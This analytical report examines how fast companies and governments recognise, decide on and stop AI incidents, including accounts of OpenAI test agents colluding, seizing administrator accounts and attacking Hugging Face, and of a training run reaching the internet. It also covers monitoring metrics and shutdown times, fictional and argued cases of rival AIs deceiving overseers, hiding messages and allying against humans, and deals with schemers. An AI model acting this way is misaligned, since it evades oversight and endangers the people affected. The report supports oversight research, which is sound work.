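OpenAI acted within six hours of the July 19 alert, but that was eight and a half days after the break-in and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

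### Earlier chances to stop the agents

OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by stopping its hacking tests at any time in the two weeks before it. The on-call staff who investigated the June 27 alert correctly concluded that agents in one of these tests were exchanging messages and using a shared service to move around the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the same service. The responders took it offline, had a replacement running within hours, and let the tests resume on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on July 8, a little over three days before they reached Hugging Face.

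Staff responded quickly on July 5, but they treated the problem as a fault in the service. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were. Like the Israeli officers who discussed the SIM cards in 2023, they had the facts but prepared for a smaller problem.

These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI often ran several tests at once, and staff struggled to keep up with the data, according to a Reuters account in Shepparton News. An agent that behaves oddly in a hacking test is hardly surprising, and we don't know how many similar alerts staff were right to dismiss.

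OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But people had already read an alert 14 days before the break-in and decided to carry on, so another alert would have helped only if they had judged it differently.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. METR published the findings on August 26 (METR, 2026).

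According to Redwood Research, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the June alert or the response on July 19. OpenAI provided the times of both events, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike and others to check its key findings.

Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), the act would give the secretary of homeland security emergency powers over AI. The paper still described it as a proposal in November, so it had not given anyone new powers by then.

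California sued on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The European Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time of the break-in, because its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models did not begin until August 2. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as soon as that month.

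Legal action normally takes this long because it has to establish what happened and who is responsible. Such cases may make companies more careful, but they come too late to stop the incidents that prompted them.

### Two faster government actions

Governments have acted sooner when they could use an existing power against a visible product. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare.

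The withdrawal lasted 19 days, but measuring how quickly the government responded would require the date officials first learned of whatever prompted the order. The case shows that the US government can take a model off the market without waiting for Congress. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has already escaped its developer's control, because Anthropic controlled these models and could withdraw them itself.

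The other case involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. On January 14, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26.

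The first national block came a little over two weeks after the images began to spread, and X announced its broader restriction a few days later. The problem should have been easy to recognize, since users were posting the images in public and victims were complaining. Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked websites before. Even so, people made and shared the images for weeks, including over the New Year holiday.

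Officials had no comparable view of the OpenAI agents, which were working inside a company's test environment. Even the company took nine days to connect them with the attack.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's written policy was to halt development of a model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) noted in July that the policy was voluntary. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It announced the same day that it was pausing Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements.

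On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider, two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

The response time depends on what prompted the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, which would make the Astra finding the more likely trigger. But if the two-week pause was over by August 18, it had begun by August 4, three days before that finding.

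Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One company's pause therefore did not stop its main competitor. A government that wanted every developer to pause would have needed to persuade or order each of them.

A second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that, according to the account that Pistillo and colleagues quote. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a system that should have shut the run down automatically had failed.

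OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models. The suspension became public within a week, when Kahn (2026) reported it in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Training resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Noticing the September problem took at most 18 minutes, and stopping it took nearly nine tenths of the total time. In July, by contrast, most of the eight and a half days passed before the alert. Better monitoring seems to have made recognition much faster, though the September incident was also simpler, with a single run to examine.

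### How long the order to stop takes

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop research jobs. It can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The 35 seconds cover only implementation, not the time people take to give the order.

Under its August targets, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

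Suppose the system detects such a violation at noon. Staff may hear of it at 12:30 and have until 1:00 to rule out a false alarm. If they order a halt at 1:00, the model stops 35 seconds later. Those 35 seconds are about 1 per cent of the total, so reducing them to five would make almost no difference. Giving staff ten minutes to decide instead of 30 would save a third of the time.

The incidents suggest that orders can take longer than this. On June 27, nobody gave an order. On July 19, staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. If the August rule covered the September 20 alert, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the first bad behaviour, but it continued for about two hours past that point. They may have given the order promptly and then struggled to carry it out after the automatic shutdown failed, in which case the new system would have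 prevented most of the delay. It would have prevented very little of it if they spent the time deciding.

The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, because it requires staff to stop a run when they are unsure. On June 27 they let the test continue when they saw no need to stop it. A needless pause wastes some computing time, a much smaller loss than a government faces when it calls up reserves unnecessarily.

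If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the training job is supposed to stop automatically, without anyone ordering it, much as a circuit breaker halts trading. The failure in September is a reason to keep testing that mechanism.

Halting a model's output also does not undo what the model has already done. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. If the agents had left working programs on other companies' computers, OpenAI would have needed those companies' help to remove them.

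### Deadlines for telling the government

Laws on AI incidents mostly set deadlines for reporting them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice specifies how many days they have. California's law took effect in January 2026. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter American rule modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

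| Rule | Clock starts when the company | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | learns that its model was involved | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | learns that its model was involved | 5 days |
| EU code, death | learns that its model was involved | 10 days |
| California, critical safety incident | discovers the incident | 15 days |
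| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the risk | 24 hours |
| Ortega's proposal | discovers the incident | 24 hours |

All of these reporting periods begin after most of the time spent recognizing an incident has passed. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack a day after it found evidence of its agents' involvement, within both the five-day limit in the EU code and the 15-day limit in California. But the disclosure came 24 days after staff had investigated the first alert. A government that relied on any of these deadlines could have heard nothing until the attack was over.

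The definition of an incident can therefore matter more than the number of hours. California mainly counts events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody may not qualify. TechRadar reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about another case, in which its agents took over a German wiki forum. OpenAI replied that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

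Ortega's definition would catch problems earlier. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. It would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not get out of their test environment, what its team saw around May 26 would have weakened that claim, and the government would have heard about it more than six weeks before the break-in.

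However, Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Ortega notes that companies could write such cases for internal use too, and the 2026 incidents are a strong argument for requiring it. Officials would then receive more reports of minor problems and would need enough staff to pick out the serious reports.

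Even a 24-hour deadline is long compared with the half-hour that American nuclear plants have to classify and report an emergency. But AI companies lack the kind of agreed emergency categories that nuclear plants practise with, so an equally short deadline would probably produce hurried reports that officials could not interpret.

### Measuring the delay inside companies

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want companies to report a measure called time-to-review-and-patch. It is the sum of three delays: from an agent's action to a monitor flagging it, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In the September incident, these were up to 15 minutes, 3 minutes and 2.5 hours.

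The first two delays roughly make up recognition time. The third combines decision and implementation time, so it would not show whether staff hesitated or a shutdown system failed. Companies could separate the two with little extra effort by recording when someone gives the order.

A sudden increase in the total could warn a government that a company's staff were falling behind. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter these, and people review about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, staff would take 100 weeks to clear them at that rate. They would surely work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but it is unclear whether that would be fast enough.

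The measure could also mislead, because a company can reduce its average by dismissing flags quickly. The staff who investigated the June 27 alert might have scored well on speed of review. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, in which testers plant flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They also want companies to report separately any cases in which AI agents stop other agents without human review, because pressure to report short times may lead companies to allow this.

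There are too few cases so far to calculate a typical response time. Pistillo and colleagues list incidents from 2026 at all the leading AI companies, but the most precise timings come from two incidents at OpenAI, and mostly from OpenAI's own accounts. We know about both because OpenAI eventually noticed them, so they may make recognition look faster than it usually is.

None of these incidents involved rival AI systems fighting each other. In July, agents running on two different OpenAI models shared tools and stolen credentials, and used a common message board to settle conflicts between their plans. The closest to a contest came when Hugging Face used AI models to detect and analyse the attack. People directed that defence and learned who had built the attacking agents only when OpenAI contacted them.

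## Experiments and exercises on deciding under time pressure

If OpenAI cut the time its staff have to rule out a false alarm from 30 minutes to ten, they might misjudge more cases. Experimenters can measure the effect of a shorter deadline by giving similar people the same problem with different deadlines and comparing their decisions. Past crises don't allow this comparison because nobody can rerun them with a shorter deadline.

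### A review for the US Defense Department

*Crisis Management* (Shapiro and Gilbert, 1975) draws 81 propositions from more than 100 studies relevant to crisis decisions. Shapiro and Gilbert considered fifteen areas of research solid enough to guide policy, including the effects of time pressure. People who feel short of time tend to consider fewer options, choose wrongly more often and decide before they have to. In a crisis, people also feel that time is passing faster than it is, so a minister with six hours to decide might commit after three.

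To count as well supported, a proposition needed at least two studies, sound methods, and either evidence from real decisions or a judgement that it "seems intuitively applicable" to them. Much of the evidence on time pressure came from laboratories. In a 1958 experiment, people who had to make five times as many decisions in the same time made fifteen times as many errors, so their error rate per decision tripled. In another experiment, people in a hurry made more mistakes in a word-choice task.

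Such tasks often have a right answer that the experimenter knows, unlike the choice between a blockade and an air strike. Shapiro and Gilbert acknowledge this difference, and they found no research on whether stress impairs the thinking of experienced foreign policy officials as much as that of laboratory subjects.

Some time pressure can help. In one experiment, small groups got more done as time pressure rose from low to moderate, then less as it became high. Stress in general seems to affect performance in a similar way, but researchers had not established the level at which performance starts to fall.

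A fast crisis also brings more information than people can absorb. Siegfried Streufert and his colleagues ran simulations in which groups received between 2 and 25 pieces of information per decision period. As the number rose to 10 or 12, groups made more decisions that were part of a plan. Beyond that, they made fewer such decisions, but simple retaliation against the other side kept increasing. Leaders who receive too many reports may therefore keep responding to each of a rival's moves after they have stopped pursuing a strategy.

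### Simulated crises and the leaders of 1914

Hermann defined a crisis by its threat, short time and surprise, and studied each condition separately in a simulation of international politics. Groups with less time proposed more options, especially when the threat was high. Groups with more time used it for other parts of the decision. These results conflict with a finding that Shapiro and Gilbert had listed as well supported, that time pressure reduces the number of options.

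More options did not necessarily lead to better choices, because participants in a crisis also glossed over important differences between the options. Groups proposed more options when they had expected the situation than when it surprised them. Planning ahead may therefore improve a decision as well as speed it up.

Margaret Hermann analysed eleven runs of a similar simulation, in which 163 US Navy petty officers played national leaders. The players became more anxious and hostile as the threat grew and time got shorter. The most anxious and hostile players also sent more messages and held more conferences, so stress made them more active. It is harder to tell whether stress made their decisions worse.

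The political scientist Ole Holsti analysed what leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War. As stress increased, they saw fewer options for themselves and more for their adversaries. Each government could then believe that only the other side was able to stop. Holsti found the same pattern in the Cuban missile crisis.

Some leaders also changed their goals as their policies failed. Kaiser Wilhelm wrote that if Germany was to bleed to death, "England shall at least lose India".

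In 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, and Germany later gave Russia 12 hours. Danger and exhaustion increased at the same time, so Holsti could not isolate the effect of these short deadlines. Leaders also had reason to write that they had no choice, because they wanted others to blame the enemy.

### Being quick and feeling late

Two experiments with doctors suggest that hurrying and feeling behind schedule have different effects. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) gave 42 medical residents eight written cases and told one group after each case that they were behind schedule. That group scored 33 per cent for accuracy, compared with 51 per cent for the other group.

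In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues asked about 200 residents to diagnose cases on a computer, telling some to be quick and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer, but both groups were right about 45 per cent of the time. The cases and the doctors differed between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, a chair who calmly sets a short deadline may do less harm than one who keeps reminding everyone how late it is.

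Time pressure could lower accuracy by leading people to consider fewer possibilities. In a simulated rape investigation, police officers under time pressure came up with fewer explanations of what had happened (Alison et al., 2013). An official who settles too early on one explanation of a cyberattack could respond to the wrong country.

Even a short delay can reduce retaliation. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Grimm and Mengel studied a game in which one player offers to share some money with another. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Players accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers when they answered at once, but 60 to 80 per cent after waiting about ten minutes. The stakes were tiny compared with those of a war, but many governments could wait ten minutes before responding.

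Waiting may also lose the chance to act. Imagine that a group has a 50 per cent chance of choosing an option that works if it decides after one hour, 70 per cent after six hours and 80 per cent after a day. If the opening has a constant chance *h* of closing each hour, and the group needs no time to carry out its decision, then:

chance of success after *t* hours = chance of a good choice × (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>

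| Group decides after | Chance of a good choice | Success if *h* is 5% | Success if *h* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 48% | 40% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 51% | 18% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 23% | Under 1% |

With these invented figures, six hours of thought is slightly better than one hour if the opening closes slowly, and much worse if it closes quickly. This assumes a bad choice is no worse than doing nothing. If a bad choice could start a war, the group would have more reason to wait.

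### Exercises on AI emergencies

The *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* at RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of exercises on disruption caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. The players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

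The second half was set one week later. The players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

In the first half, players struggled to choose a response because they did not know who had attacked. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. But if AI agents were responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. They did find some steps that made sense whoever had attacked, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

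The players also did not know which systems the government could shut down, or how. In all four runs they wanted international cooperation, including with China, but doubted that anyone could arrange it quickly enough without existing channels. The players in two runs discussed what to ask of the public, and neither group reached agreement. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

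After one week, the organisers told the players who was responsible, but real officials might have to wait longer. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

European officials had similar trouble deciding what they were facing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model to carry out cyberattacks. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether this was one. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model, and their negotiations with other countries were too slow.

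Another RAND scenario involved the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in ten exercises gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Players in these exercises seem to have worried at least as much about recognising a crisis as about deciding what to do. The agreement across exercises is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND used the same method each time and designed the scenarios to be hard to interpret.

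*Intelligence Rising*, a game about competition to develop AI, covers years of development, so it offers little evidence about decisions made within hours. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games and concluded that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial. If so, governments would do best to arrange cooperation in the years before a crisis, when they may see less need for it.

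None of these exercises shows how fast a real government would act. Players know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which may make them bolder or less careful. The RAND players started with everyone in the room and experts ready to brief them. Only 17 of the 50 players in the robot scenario were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

RAND's account of that scenario gives no times for individual decisions, and other organisers publish even less. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour exercise with more than 50 participants, but the US cybersecurity agency did not disclose what kind of incident they faced.

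### The first six hours

RAND's exercise began with the players already in a meeting, which real officials would first have to call. *Short-Fuse Crisis Checklist* (Stares and Ladnier, 2026) is a guide for White House and State Department staff facing a crisis with little or no warning. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published it in July.

The guide's tasks for the first six hours are to check on embassy personnel and American citizens, find out what happened and who is involved, notify the right offices, and decide whether senior officials need to meet. It lists questions about the goal of American policy, its risks and its legal limits under the first 24 to 72 hours. Its estimated times are hours for public statements, hours to days for diplomacy, and days to weeks for military, economic and coalition measures.

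The checklist reflects what two experienced planners consider feasible in crises in general, not in AI emergencies. American officials acted faster in 1973, when they ordered a worldwide military alert in two hours, but they already had forces on duty and a standard procedure for raising their readiness. An official who wanted to disconnect data centres across several countries would have neither, and might need most of the first six hours to find out whom to call.

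Checklists can improve decisions under pressure when people know what kind of emergency they face. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested them with 17 surgical teams in 106 simulated emergencies, such as severe bleeding. Teams missed 6 per cent of the essential steps with a checklist and 23 per cent without one. Doctors had agreed on those steps beforehand, whereas nobody has tested a list of steps for stopping hostile AI agents in a real emergency.

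### Whether practice makes officials faster

Training can speed up decisions without making them worse, at least for familiar problems. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared chess players' moves in normal games and in games with only seconds per move. The masters' moves were almost as good in the fast games, while weaker players' moves got much worse. Skilled players can often recognise a good move without comparing many alternatives, but they learned this over thousands of games with the same rules.

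The evidence from organisations is thinner. Shapiro and Gilbert cite a simulated personnel decision in which managers with more supervisory experience decided faster and more accurately. They thought the study worth repeating with crisis managers. They were more confident in the finding that established groups made fewer errors than newly assembled ones. When members disagreed, established groups came up with new options, while new groups tended to water down the existing ones. A government could therefore benefit from having the same people practise together, even if the real crisis differs from the one they rehearsed.

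Preparation can also make leaders decide too quickly. Hermann thought leaders who had already planned for a situation might respond almost by reflex, with little time to consider major alternatives. When China began shelling the island of Quemoy in August 1958, the United States quickly reinforced its fleet nearby. The journalist Stewart Alsop argued that Washington had made the basic decisions in 1954 and 1955. This saved time in 1958, but a plan several years old could be dangerous if the adversary has changed.

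RAND could test whether preparation helps in an AI emergency. Smith and colleagues are considering new runs of the robot scenario in which players have ready-made plans or can quickly identify the attacker. The notetaker who already attends each session could also record when the players agree on each recommendation, and experts who do not know which groups had plans could judge the results. RAND could then measure both the time saved and any loss of quality.

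## Whether human institutions could use an opening between rival AI systems

No government has yet had to act on a split between rival AI systems, so the best guide is how long institutions took at each stage of other emergencies. The ranges below cover the cases in earlier sections. Most of those cases are famous, so the ranges don't represent typical response times.

| Institution | Clock starts | Recognition | Decision | Implementation |
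|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents and advisers, 1950–73 | Attack, spy flight or Soviet message | Minutes to 2 days | 2 hours to 5 days | A few hours to 4½ days |
| Governments warned of a surprise attack, 1941–2023 | First usable warning | 19 minutes to over 3 months | 8 minutes to 5½ hours | Often unfinished when the attack came |
| UN Security Council, 1950–2026 | Violence begins | Not separated from decision | Same day to 39 days, if nobody vetoed | 1 day to over a year |
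| WHO, three emergencies | First known patient falls ill | 11 to 77 days until WHO heard | 12 to 148 days until it declared an emergency | 39 and 53 days until Italy and Britain locked down |
| Officials at Chernobyl and Fukushima | Explosion or tsunami | 2 to 19 hours | 2 to 14 hours | 4 to 18 hours |
| Bank of England, 2022 | Government announces tax cuts | 3½ to 4½ days | Under a day | Same day |
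| US market regulators, 2010 | Flash Crash | Same day, after it had ended | 35 days to approve a rule | Seconds, in later crashes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Agents' first serious misbehaviour | 18 minutes to 8 days | Up to 5½ hours | Up to 10 days |

The columns do not separate the stages perfectly. For example, WHO heard of each outbreak before it understood how serious the outbreak was, so some of the time counted as decision was spent on recognition. The shortest times in a table row also come from different crises, so their sum would not describe any actual crisis.

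The quickest complete responses in the table are OpenAI's in September 2026, which took under three hours, and the American alert of 1973, which officials ordered in two hours and carried out within a few more. In both cases, people gave orders to an organisation they already controlled. To use an opening between rival AI systems, institutions would probably have to act on computers in other countries or belonging to other companies.

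### What using an opening would take

Officials would have to see that the AI systems had split, trust the evidence, choose an action, agree on it with other governments, and carry it out. The first two steps are recognition, and the next two are decision.

A split between rival AI systems might leave traces only in company records that no official reads, and a company can hold those records for some time before it has a reason to look at them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic between agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only in a July audit. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

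The most useful evidence of a split might come from one of the rivals, and officials would have good reason to doubt it. An AI system that aims to help people would report a dangerous rival, but a dangerous system would also accuse its rival to get it shut down. Officials would learn very little from the accusation alone, so they would need evidence they could check themselves, such as the location of a hidden copy.

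The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, shows how even this might fail. The US government orders two leading AI systems, Elara-3 and Agent-4, to test each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has removed the clearest evidence from its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. By then Chinese hackers have stolen a copy of Agent-4 with its secret help.

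*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worse during an opening between rival AI systems, because the opening may close before the data arrive. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results harder to trust.

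Choosing an action would be difficult even with good evidence. Officials could shut down both systems, help the weaker one, offer one of them a deal, or wait while the two weaken each other. Helping one side might leave it dominant, which would turn a multipolar outcome into a unipolar one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a human reviewer has real control over an AI system only with evidence clear enough to act on, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and a practical way to change what happens. A minister who learns of a split at short notice might have the authority but lack clear evidence, time to weigh it, and a practical way to intervene.

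Governments would then have to agree, unless one of them controlled all the relevant computers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes building an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let the world halt dangerous AI work on demand. Governments in a crisis would then have to decide only whether to use it. The paper lists about 400 open research questions, including how international a halt would need to be, on what time scale, and what a suitable emergency plan would look like. Nobody can say how long a halt would take until somebody answers those questions.

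The effects of the action would also have to last. When OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who describe this episode, ask companies to say whether anyone has ever used the company's power to stop a system, or tested it with independent observers watching. A government planning to rely on such a power would want the same information.

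### A model of finishing in time

A simple model relates the length of the stages to the length of the opening. Assume that a stage has the same chance of ending in any hour, however long it has already taken. Its length is then exponentially distributed, with some mean *m*. Assume that openings close in the same way, after *w* on average. The stage ends at a rate of 1/*m* and the opening closes at a rate of 1/*w*, so the chance that the stage ends first is:

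(1/*m*) / (1/*m* + 1/*w*) = 1 / (1 + *m*/*w*)

An opening that is still there after the first stage will last, on average, as much longer as a new one would. The same formula therefore applies to each later stage, and the chance of finishing every stage before the opening closes is the product of 1/(1 + *m*/*w*) over the stages.

Suppose that recognition takes one day on average, decision three days and implementation three days. Each of these is somewhat faster than Kennedy's government managed in 1962. If openings last one day on average, the chance is:

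1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 ≈ 3 per cent

If they last thirty days on average, it is:

0.97 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 80 per cent

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the stages of a response to an AI conflict, or the length of an opening.

A response that takes seven days on average would miss a fifth of openings that last thirty days on average, because many of those openings would be short. About 21 per cent would close within a week. If every opening lasted exactly thirty days, people would finish in time in more than 99 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent if every opening lasted exactly one day.

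The stages are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing crisis would probably slow recognition, decision and implementation together. In the extreme case, a crisis that takes twice as long as usual to recognise also takes twice as long to decide on and to deal with. The chance of success then becomes 1/(1 + 7/*w*), which is about 13 per cent for one-day openings and 81 per cent for thirty-day openings. The average response still takes seven days, but the delays fall on the same few crises, so more of the others are quick at every stage.

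The stages could also offset each other, for example if a government that decides hastily then needs longer to carry out its decision. If they offset each other exactly, so that every response took seven days, the chance would be 0.1 per cent for one-day openings and 79 per cent for thirty-day openings. Dependence between stages therefore hardly affects the chance when openings are long, and although it changes the chance by a large factor when they are short, the chance stays low.

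The result also depends on how many stages an analyst counts. Splitting recognition into two half-day steps and decision into two steps of a day and a half reduces the figure for one-day openings from 3 to 2 per cent, even though the average response time stays the same. The model is better for comparing long openings with short ones than for predicting whether people would succeed.

### Rivals that settle without people

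Some writers expect rival AI systems to leave people no opening. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person) with different goals, and expects that they would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that such systems could check each other's promises by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do reliably.

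In one of his examples, an AI system that secretly wants to make staples designs tiny machines. Another system, which secretly wants to make paperclips, checks the design for safety. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. The checker can verify this commitment, so it approves. The humans who assigned one system to check the other see a successful safety check and no sign of a rivalry they could use.

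This argument holds only if the systems can verify each other's commitments. Yudkowsky says that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can, which means it might work before then.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems can read each other's code. It argues that powerful parties who hate each other often combine against weaker ones because they "can iterate on negotiations between each other faster". In its example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other by making one of them a sensible offer. The two powers meet many times before the tribe's next meeting with that power, and they use the offer in their own bargaining. Each works out what the tribe is doing, and eventually the other power makes a better offer than the tribe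 could.

Delay would matter in the same way for governments. If officials met an AI system's representatives once a week, and that system exchanged one proposal a minute with its rival, the two systems would exchange about 10,000 proposals between meetings. A cabinet that took three days to approve an offer might be responding to a situation that no longer existed. The rivals would not always settle, since some disputes have no outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. But if there were one, they would find it before people could offer something better.

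The essay also suggests that AI systems could hide messages to each other in ordinary text, through small choices of phrasing that people would not notice. Officials might then mistake partners for rivals and accept a tip from one system without knowing that both had agreed on it.

AI systems might also choose when to split. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and a Chinese system called Deep-2 provoke a crisis because the United States is about to overtake them, even though they put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. Real systems could wait for a holiday, an election or a war. If each stage of the institutions' response took twice as long at such a moment, their chance of success in the model would fall from 3 per cent to under 1 per cent for one-day openings, and from 80 to 65 per cent for thirty-day openings.

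### Rivals that need people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, tentatively judge that people would be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. In their example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If a single system wins, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is friendly, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will probably be friendly and can speak up for people. Even if few are friendly, "humanity may still wield influence as part of a strategic coalition".

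The comparison depends on what a friendly minority could achieve. Ten friendly systems out of a hundred might protect people if the other 90 were divided, but would probably fail if the 90 worked together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become casualties of a long war between AI systems. They still favor the multipolar outcome, provided such wars are rare.

A commenter on the essay about the tribe raised a related objection. The commenter argued that misaligned systems are natural enemies because each wants power for itself, while partly aligned systems share some concern for people and could form an alliance around it. The commenter compared them to the Allies in the Second World War, who had more in common than the Axis powers did. If so, people would not need to find an opening, because some of the systems would come to them.

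People might also be able to offer an AI system more credible promises than a rival AI could. Courts and contracts give human promises some weight, whereas a system that plans to break the law and deceive its developers is a risky partner for another system. People would need a deal with only one system, because a single defector could expose all the others. However, AI systems might arrange for each to keep the means to punish the others, and then they would not need to trust promises. People might also be unable to tell whether a proposed deal would leave them in charge.

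Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that deals with early misaligned systems could help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous systems built later. Such deals would suit the pace of human institutions much better than an offer made during a conflict, because a company could spend months working out what it could credibly promise. If a later system began to plot, its earlier rival would already have a reason to report it.

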